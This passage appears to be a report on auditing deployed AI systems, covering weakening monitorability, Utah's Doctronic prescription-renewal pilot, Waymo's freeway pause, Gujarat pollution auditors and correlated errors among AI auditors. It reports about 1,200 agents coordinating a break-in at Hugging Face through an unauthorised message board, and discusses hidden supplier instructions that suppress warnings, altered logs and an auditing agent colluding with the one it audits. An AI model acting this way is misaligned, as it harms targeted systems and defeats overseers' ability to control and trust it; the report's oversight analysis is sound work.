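Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight*, based on 25 expert interviews, concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode unless developers acted to preserve them. Seven months later, in December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues'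 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or needs a lot of reasoning. An auditor should therefore ask for the original reasoning rather than a summary, and compare it with independent records of what the agent did.

### Many agents at once

Every method described so far examines one agent at a time. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) communicated through an unauthorised message board. Agents used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research, which investigated in August. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total,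 according to the opening of their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). Testing one of these agents alone would have missed the coordination, because it would have had no other agent to coordinate with.

Agents can also cause problems together without communicating. For example, the company with the invoice agent might have a second agent that confirms deliveries and answers suppliers' emails. Whenever the invoice agent holds back a payment, the supplier sends reminders, and the second agent may learn that confirming the delivery stops the reminders. The invoice agent then pays for goods that haven't arrived, although each payment matches an approved order and a confirmed delivery. A test of the second agent alone might include no reminders, so the agent would have no reason to confirm a delivery early. To find the problem, the auditor could run both agents on several weeks of work in a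 copy of the company's systems and compare the confirmations with the warehouse's records.

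## How should human review be reduced, and what must be checked afterwards?

A company whose system has done well in tests may still want people to review its first real decisions, and then reduce that review gradually as results come in. Utah has been trying this with prescriptions since January 2026. The state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules so that an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, could renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Most of these drugs treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

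The patient confirms their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change the treatment or renew a controlled substance.

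### Utah's three phases

The plan for withdrawing review is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
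| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase one, the system is decision support, provided that the physicians really consider each case. In phase two, it starts to automate prescription renewals. A physician who then finds a mistake may still reach the patient in time, but the prescription has already gone out.

Press accounts of the plan differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* gives a threshold of 250 refills, followed by a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases. Medical Economics (2026) puts the threshold at 250 decisions in each class of drug. The state's description of phase two, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), matches the agreement. But the state can amend the plan in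 writing, so an auditor should ask for the version in force.

Counting by class would be a much stricter rule. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so physicians would have to review at least 2,250 decisions before review could be reduced for every class. With a single threshold of 250 patients, some classes may hardly appear. If 4% of 250 renewals were for blood thinners, physicians would have seen ten of them. Even if all ten were right, the error rate for blood thinners could be as high as 26%.

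### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations. For the rest, they wanted more information, such as lab results, and a second physician then reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

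Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase one covers 250 patients and was still under way in August, which suggests a few hundred requests at most, unless the state had extended the phase. With 250 requests, there would be 180 recommendations. The 95% confidence interval would then be 86% to 94% for the first agreement rate and 94% to 99% for the second.

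The pilot could pass or fail depending on which agreement rate the state uses. With a 95% pass mark, the system would fail at 91% and pass at 97%. The pilot agreement includes this rate among its benchmarks but sets no pass mark and no rule for counting second opinions.

A second opinion could only raise the approval rate, because the second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned. The published results imply that both physicians questioned the same 3% of recommendations. If the second physician had read every recommendation and questioned 9%, as the first did, at least one of them would have questioned 9 + 9 − 3 = 15%, and both would have approved only 85%. The same system could therefore score 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether a renewal needs approval from both physicians, the first, or either.

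For an audit, 91% seems the fairest figure, because a single reviewer would have let the renewal through that often. The auditor should find out what happened in the other 9% of cases. After about three months, the state office reported that the disagreements it had received carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk", and this finding is more informative than any of the three percentages.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the system as often as with each other. That is plausible, since the two physicians in the example above would give the same answer in 88% of cases. But this agreement is weak evidence of safety, because the physicians judged each renewal on the same information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, the system and both physicians could approve renewing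 a blood thinner that might now cause dangerous bleeding. To find such errors, an auditor would have to call some of the patients and take their history again, or compare the system's notes with their medical records.

### Who reviewed the system, and who objected

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. An auditor would want to measure how many wrong recommendations they catch, and could do so by planting errors. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). By August the state had started an independent review, but the published results still came from the company.

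In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it started, and they argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical decision because the patient may need a different dose or have developed side effects. The board ratified the letter unanimously in May, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), and the state has since set up a working group with the board. The American College of Physicians is concerned by any plan to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a physician's review at the time. Requiring that review would rule out phases two and three.

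The state refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was reviewing every renewal. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gave the same reason for recommending that patients be encouraged, but not required, to share their health records with the system. That reason will no longer apply when phase one ends. The office also argued that the pilot had already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most, but this is doubtful because the memo proposes requiring current lab results for three blood thinners still on the list. Before phase two begins, an auditor should ask the state to reconsider every safeguard it left out because physicians were reviewing each case.

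The office's comparison with ordinary care is a better argument. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of renewals with little individual review, and most states let pharmacists issue emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. Patients may also become ill if a delay leaves them without medicine. But the memo concedes that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

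Outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, concludes that the safeguards make harm to "typical users" unlikely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The conclusion about typical users covers patients who answer honestly, so a safety case would need a separate claim about people who lie to obtain a drug.

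### What the phases could miss

Suppose phase one ends without a serious error in 250 decisions. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, about 12 of the 1,000 patients in phase two would receive a seriously wrong renewal before anyone reviewed it. If physicians find no serious error in phase two either, the upper bound falls to 0.24%, which still allows 24 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals.

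Phase three is much less likely to reveal a problem. If 0.5% of decisions are seriously wrong, 1,000 renewals contain about five serious errors. A random check of 10% has a 90% chance of missing each one, so the chance of missing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With a 5% check, which the agreement also permits, that chance is about 77%. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of them, the chance that a 10% check finds none of the five rises to about 73%.

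Physicians who check a 10% sample of renewals miss nine errors on average before they find the first, however rare errors are. If 0.5% of renewals are seriously wrong, physicians have to check about 600 for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample takes six months to reach 600, and about 30 patients receive a seriously wrong renewal in that time.

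### Checking the risky cases more often

Physicians can catch more serious errors with the same number of reviews if they focus on the cases most likely to go wrong. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 monthly renewals are for blood thinners and other risky drugs, and that four of the five serious errors are among them. With 100 reviews, physicians could check all 50 risky renewals and a random 50 of the other 950. If they recognise 60% of the errors they review, the chance of missing all five falls from 73% with a fully random sample to about 2.5%. They could also review the risky renewals before these go to the pharmacy, which would protect patients as well as measure the error rate.

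The office's memo proposes something similar. A patient who takes one of the three blood thinners would first answer questions about bleeding and other warning signs, and any "yes" would send the request to a physician. The patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days, and a physician would then review the case twice a year. The memo also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. According to the slides for the medical board, the state has removed one drug.

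Some reviews should stay random, because the people who decided which drugs are risky may be wrong. If a month's 50 reviews of ordinary renewals find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for that group is still about 6%, and lowering it to 0.5% would take a year of reviews without an error. The company also has to weight the two groups by their share of renewals when it reports an overall error rate. If physicians find three errors among the 50 risky renewals and none among the 50 ordinary ones, the estimate is 6% of the 5% of renewals that are risky, or 0.3% overall. Dividing three errors by 100 reviews would give 3%, which is ten times too high.

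### Deciding in advance when to stop

The state says it can modify or cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met", but the benchmarks have no numbers, so nobody can show that the company has missed them. Before each phase, the parties should agree on what counts as a serious error, who decides whether one has occurred, and how many cases the phase needs. If the tolerable rate of serious errors is 0.5%, phase one should continue until physicians have reviewed about 600 decisions without a serious error. If the parties want to allow for one error, they should plan for about 940 decisions from the start.

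Restoring review should be easier than removing it. Suppose that in phase three the tolerable rate of serious errors is 0.05%, and physicians check 100 random renewals a month. A system exactly at that limit has only about a 5% chance of showing a serious error in a given month, so a single error would justify a return to full review. Over a year, the same system would have about a 45% chance of causing at least one false alarm. This seems acceptable, because a false alarm takes up some weeks of physicians' time, whereas ignoring a real one could lead to a patient's death.

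The rules should also cover adjustments to the system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, though the state office wrote that it was not rushing to reduce overcaution. The system escalated 28% of requests, and 31% of those escalations were overly cautious, or about 9% of all requests. If the system starts approving these, it will make a kind of decision it never made in phase one, in cases close to the line between safe and unsafe. Those cases should go back to review before the prescription is issued, even if all other cases no longer need it.

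### Drift and unreported harm

A system can become less safe even if nobody changes it, because the cases it receives or the right answers to them can change. Engineers call this drift. In Utah, the first patients were volunteers, and the office acknowledges it does not know how they differ from other patients. According to Doctronic, many patients have since come back with second and third prescriptions, so the system may be handling more people whose drugs could interact.

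The pilot could also cause drift itself. A patient's first renewal through the system follows a clinician's prescription, but the fourth may follow three renewals by the system. The medical board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when he sees people after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. The agreement limits the number of refills between visits to a clinician, and an auditor should test whether the system enforces that limit.

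Serious errors are too rare to reveal drift quickly, so the company should also track common events. If 28% of 1,000 monthly requests normally go to a physician, chance alone will rarely move this share outside 25% to 31%. The company should therefore investigate a fall to 20%, though the cause may be harmless. Rerunning a fixed set of test cases every month helps explain such a shift. If the system's answers have changed, someone has probably altered the software; otherwise, the patients have probably changed.

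Doctronic must report complaints and any harm from a renewal that it learns of, but the agreement sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents. After about three months, the state office had received no reports of serious incidents. This is weak evidence of safety, because a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may never tell Doctronic, and the hospital may not know that an AI system renewed the drug. The auditor can look for harm directly by contacting a random sample of patients a month after their renewals. Pharmacists are another good source, because each renewal they receive is labelled as coming from an AI system.

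### Changes agreed in advance

Under the agreement, the system is expected to change during the pilot, for example by using clinical outcomes in its training. But the agreement doesn't specify which changes would require the company to repeat a phase. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned that vendors may be able to change a system significantly after its adoption with less scrutiny than it received at first.

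The FDA can authorise future changes to an AI medical device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The maker of a medical device normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI device can submit a plan along with the device. The plan describes the future changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new authorisation, provided that they pass the agreed tests.

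The main advantage is that the company commits to a pass mark before it has a new version to defend. But if it tries ten versions on the same test cases, it may choose one that happens to suit those cases, so an auditor should keep some cases the developer has never seen. A company that rents its AI model also needs a contract that stops the supplier from replacing the model without notice.

It is unclear whether the FDA's rules apply to Doctronic. The company regards its system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Utah could still write a similar plan into its own agreement.

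### When an audit's conclusion expires

An audit report should list the events that would make its conclusion unreliable, and the company should have to tell the auditor when one occurs. For a system like Doctronic's, the list might look like this:

| Event | What the audit no longer supports | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The company tunes the system to approve more requests | The error rate among renewals | Review the newly approved kinds of case before issue |
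| The company replaces the underlying model | All test results that depend on the model | Repeat the tests, then review every renewal for a while |
| The company adds a drug | Any claim about the whole list of drugs | Start the new drug in phase one |
| More patients take several drugs | The overall error rate | Recalculate it from the rate in each group |
| A serious error comes to light | The claim that such errors are rare enough | Restore full review for similar cases until someone finds the cause |
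| A year passes without any of these | The assumption that nobody missed a change | Check a fresh sample |

Most of these events affect only part of the conclusion. If Doctronic adds injectable drugs, as it hopes to, the results for blood pressure pills are still as valid as before.

Results also don't carry over to a different task or to another company's system. In October 2026 Utah authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). A first prescription requires a diagnosis, while a renewal mostly relies on an existing one, so it makes sense to start this system with full review. By then the state's programme also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026), and each needs its own evidence.

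### Waymo's freeways

Operating limits may have to be tightened again even after years of good results. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026).

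An auditor could not have detected this problem from Waymo's crash statistics. The company's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. Any clear breach of a safety constraint, such as entering a closed road, is a better trigger for restoring a limit than a rise in the injury rate, even if the breach does no harm.

The taxis kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. A company can respond this narrowly only if it can switch off service for one kind of road, or one drug, without stopping the rest. An auditor can test whether it can do this before anything goes wrong.

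Waymo also issued two safety recalls on the same day, and one still had no fix by 30 November, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Until there is a fix, an auditor should ask what keeps the cars out of situations where the fault is dangerous.

The November pause was Waymo's second on freeways in 2026. Before agreeing to a third start, an auditor would want to know what Waymo checked before the second start and whether those checks included a closed road.

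## How independent is the auditor, and can AI do the auditing?

The checks described so far work only if auditors look for problems and report the ones they find. When the organization being audited chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to do neither. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory tests at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably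 not taking all the measurements they reported.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a package of changes that lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
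- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, many of them only just below it. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors signing up.

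The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up.

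The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but its timing wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect could fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software so that neither the regulator nor the auditors could choose who audited whom. India's national rules, issued in 2025, also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors to check their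 own compliance, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. The national scheme may therefore keep part of the conflict of interest that Gujarat removed.

Most outside audits of algorithms have the same conflict, because the auditee pays the auditor. A central fund and random repeat checks could work for AI too, but repeating a check is harder. Another team can measure the same chimney ten days later by the same method, but an AI agent may have changed by then, so the company would have to preserve the version the auditor examined. A second team could then rerun the test invoices or match the payments with the bank statements again. Scoring an auditor's judgement that a hazard analysis is complete would be much harder, though a regulator could remove a known hazard from the file and see whether the auditor notices.

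Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which seems sensible for a complicated AI system.

### Grading three kinds of independence

An auditor with no financial ties to the company may still check its AI agent with the same AI model, or rely on logs that the company could have edited. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales:

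| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the auditee's | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review their own work | Everything: model family and version, instructions, tools, safety filters and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | The auditee, through a second team with the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the AI provider, who control the logs |
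| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service; the model family, vendor and tools differ | The provider, but only by inventing a record before signing it, because an outside witness would expose later changes |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | No AI component; the auditor combines models from several vendors with ordinary programs whose checks anyone can repeat | Only someone who can defeat the secure hardware that certifies which code produced each record |

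An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weakness, such as a compliant auditor, a shared blind spot or a false log. Even if a regulator appoints the auditor, the audit gets a 0 if the auditor uses the auditee's model to review the agent's own account of its work. A vendor that won't disclose which model it uses can get at most a 1 on the second scale.

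Suppose the company with the invoice agent has its internal audit team check payments against bank statements, using a model and tools from a different vendor. The team gets a 1 for control and its technology gets a 2. The evidence scale mainly describes logs from the agent's own side, so bank statements don't fit it neatly, but a score of at least 2 seems right for payments. The audit's grade is then 1, and better technology would not raise it.

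The lowest-grade rule assumes that a 2 on one scale is worth about as much as a 2 on another, but nobody has measured whether this is true. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how an internal team with top grades on the other two scales would compare with an audit that scores 2 on all three, their provisional minimum for high-risk uses. In their calculations, the two find about the same share of faults on average, and the internal team does better on the kind of fault that each finds least often, even though its overall grade is lower. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. They also acknowledge that readers should consider the incentives of anyone with an interest in the market for such audits.

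### When the auditor misses what the agent missed

Let *pA* be the chance that the agent misses a certain kind of fault, such as a forged invoice, and *pB* the chance that an AI auditor misses it. If the two were independent, both would miss it with probability *pA* × *pB*. If their misses have correlation *r*, the chance is:

*pA* × *pB* + *r* × √(*pA*(1 − *pA*) × *pB*(1 − *pB*))

The share of errors that get past both the agent and the auditor is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance, which is the extra overlap that comes from failing on the same cases. If each misses 10% of forged invoices and their misses are independent, 1% get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5%, so 5.5% get past both. With a correlation of 1, the auditor catches nothing that the agent missed, and all 10% get through.

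Of 100 forged invoices that the agent missed, an independent auditor would miss 10, and an auditor whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the agent's would miss 55. Testing either auditor on a random set of forged invoices would give a miss rate of 10%, so the test would not show this difference.

Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. The design effect, used earlier for related test runs, applies here too. Ten auditors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent auditors, and adding more would never raise that number above two.

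The correlation between pairs of auditors doesn't determine how often every auditor on a panel misses the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider nine auditors that each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.44 between the misses of any two, and compare two explanations for that correlation. If every model in a family misses certain faults, all nine could miss the same 4.6% or so of faults. If faults only vary in difficulty, all nine might miss the same 0.9%. An auditor would need results from at least three models to distinguish these explanations. Hidden instructions that work on a whole model family would be the first, more dangerous kind of fault.

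### The 5.9% result

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how much an ordinary internal audit might find. A company's audit team checks a purchasing agent with a second agent from the same model family, using logs that the AI provider controls. The calculation covers four faults:

- A supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning.
- A supplier sends a duplicate invoice with altered payee details.
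- An operator rewrites the log afterwards.
- The auditing agent colludes with the agent it audits.

The audit can't find the rewritten log or the collusion, because nothing in the available records would reveal them. For the hidden instruction and the duplicate invoice, assuming that 90% of the first agent's misses have a cause that both agents share, the second agent catches 9.9% of what the first one missed. Assuming also that the team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, it reports 5.9% of what the first one missed.

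These values are assumptions, and other plausible ones give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out anything the human team finds through its own tests. The 5.9% figure illustrates how losses multiply and is not a prediction of what an internal audit will find.

In the same model, changing the technology improves fault detection more than changing the auditor. An outside firm that uses the auditee's model family finds 8.9% of faults in the worst case, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with top grades for technology and evidence finds 51.6%.

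The comparison also assumes that an auditor paid by the auditee reports 90% of what it catches. Gujarat's auditors reported far less. Under the old system, about 44% of the repeated readings were over the limit, but auditors reported only about 16% as over, or roughly 35% of the violations. With 35% in place of 90%, the strongest auditee-paid audit in the model would find about 30% of faults in the worst case instead of 77%. The model therefore doesn't show that using a different AI vendor makes up for an auditor who depends on the company for income.

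### How often language models fail together

Better evidence that language models make the same mistakes comes from tests of knowledge and reasoning rather than from audits. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer was correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Together, the nine models were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

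People also make the same mistakes as one another, but less consistently. Kohli's figures for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8 effective judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Many of Kohli's sentences were ambiguous, but models also fail together on questions with definite answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that correlations between pairs of models would predict. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. The excess suggests that a few problems defeat every model, so the more pessimistic of Ghanem and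 Al-Bander's explanations may be closer to the truth.

A majority vote among models can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Sending disagreements to a person would therefore be better for an audit than letting the majority decide, if the staff have time to look at them.

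Choosing an auditing model from a different family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how 15 models judged true and false claims, reading the judgements from the models' internal activations. Errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within them (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% for pairs from different families and 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the activations, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same one.

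This follows from the formula. If the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving the auditor's miss rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces that share to 2.9%. A weak auditor adds little even if its mistakes are almost independent. In the Claude Code experiment described earlier, the correlation between the human testers' misses and the automatic check's was only about 0.09, but the testers missed so many dangerous commands that adding them to the check hardly raised the share caught.

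A company should choose an auditing model first for its accuracy and second for how much it differs from the agent's model. It may not get both, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. A more accurate auditing model will probably miss fewer faults, but a larger share of those it misses may be ones that the agent also missed.

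Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The auditor could ask both models whether a delivery was complete and, separately, whether it was incomplete. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The method can't detect an error if both models consistently classify an incomplete delivery as complete.

### Auditors who work with AI

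AI can also help a human auditor instead of replacing one. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping chatbot, such as dangerous advice or invented product details. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI assistance, and the order varied. One AI assistant suggested prompts, another flagged possible failures in the conversation, and a third drafted the report.

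With assistance, the average share of prompts that produced the intended failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and students tried an average of 3.3 strategies instead of 2.5. The prompts they wrote themselves also succeeded more often during the assisted session (12.9% compared with 4.4%), possibly because they had learned from the suggestions. But 35 of the 71 students had no success with or without assistance, and some said that after seeing a few suggestions they wrote prompts in the same style.

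The students relied much more on the AI when judging and reporting failures. The detector flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and in 264 of those the student recorded the same type of failure. Students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

The high rate of agreement is a problem because the detector was probably inaccurate. Park and colleagues counted only 51 of the 310 prompts as successful attacks, so at least 224 of the flags were on exchanges they did not count as successes. Some of these exchanges may have contained another kind of fault, but several students complained that the detector flagged harmless answers. Students also rated 43% of the assisted exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of the unassisted ones. A company that received these reports might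 spend most of its time on problems that didn't exist.

Most of the students had never tested an AI system and had very little time, so professional auditors might accept less. The study still suggests using AI to propose tests but not to judge the results, at least until the auditor has written down a view. The assistants and the chatbot all ran on versions of Gemini 2.5, so the audit would score at most 1 for shared technology. The study did not measure which failures the assistants overlooked because of that shared technology.

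### What AI should check, and what people should repeat

The main advantage of an AI auditor is that it can examine every action. Suppose the invoice agent makes 5,000 payments a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. If an AI auditor misses 55% of the agent's errors, as in the example with a correlation of 0.5, it catches more than two of the five errors each day. A clerk who checks 50 random payments a day and never makes a mistake would find about one error every 20 working days.

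But the AI auditor also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct payments, the staff get about 50 false alarms a day along with the two real ones. After a few weeks they may dismiss the alarms without looking, as people do with other automated warnings. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model doesn't include false alarms, although they want auditors to report the false-alarm rate where someone has measured it. Financial auditors don't seem to be further ahead. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which found that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

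Many checks, such as comparing account numbers with the verified list, need only an ordinary program like the guards described earlier. A person should review what the program is supposed to check, because the same misunderstanding of the purchasing rules could affect both the program and the agent. The AI auditor can then concentrate on material that needs interpretation, such as emails about a disputed delivery.

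People should repeat the checks where a shared mistake is most likely or would cost the most. For the invoice agent, these would include:

- **Changes to a supplier's bank details.** A person calls the supplier on a number the company already had, because a convincing forged letter may deceive both models.
- **Unusual documents that both models accepted.** A person opens the original file and not the AI's summary, which may leave out whatever misled the models.
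- **Evidence for the most important claims.** If the safety case depends on the agent being unable to edit the list of accounts, a person tries to edit it with the agent's login.
- **Alarms that the AI auditor raised and then withdrew.** A person examines a sample, in case the agent's explanation persuaded the auditor too easily.

A random sample of the other payments that both models accepted is also worth checking, because it can reveal a kind of error that nobody had thought to look for. But this method finds errors slowly. In the example, a clerk who checks 50 of these payments a day would find an error about every 36 working days.

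The company can measure how much its AI auditor adds by testing it on real mistakes the agent has made, mixed with correct payments. If the auditor misses 55 of 100 such mistakes, the company has a measured miss rate and doesn't need to estimate a correlation. The test should use mistakes that clerks, suppliers or the bank discovered, because using mistakes the AI auditor found itself would make it look better than it is.

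The AI auditor also needs limits, since it reads the same untrusted documents as the agent. It should be able to read payments but not make or approve them, and its log should be stored where it can't edit it. Ghanem and Al-Bander also apply their three scales to auditing agents, and require the audit opinion to be signed by a named person with the authority to withhold it. The 150 unedited reports show how easily that signature could become a formality, so the person who signs should repeat some of the checks first.

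Someone should also check periodically which models the two systems use. If the auditing tool's vendor switched to the model that runs the invoice agent, the audit's grade for shared technology could fall from 2 to 1 or 0, even though the company had changed nothing.

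## Which institutions could carry out these audits?

A skilled and independent auditor achieves little if the company can withhold its logs or ignore the report. An auditing institution therefore also needs a right of access to the evidence, and either the power to stop an unsafe system or a close link to someone who has it. Nine kinds of institution could do some of the work. Countries differ, but the usual arrangements look like this:

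| Institution | Right of access | Expertise | Power to stop the system | Source of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Broad, from the company's board | The company's processes, often less so AI | None; it reports to the board | The company |
| Private certifiers (ISO/IEC 42006) | By contract | Management systems | Can only withdraw a certificate | The company |
| EU notified bodies | By law, for products that need their certificate | One type of product and its rules | Can block sales by refusing the certificate | The manufacturer |
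| Sector regulators | By law | Their sector; AI skills vary | Yes | Taxes or industry fees |
| Government AI institutes | Mostly by agreement | Advanced AI models | None | Taxes |
| Specialist AI evaluators | By agreement | Advanced AI models | None | Developers, donors or governments |
| Public audit offices | By law, for public bodies | Public administration; a few know AI | None; they report to parliament | Taxes |
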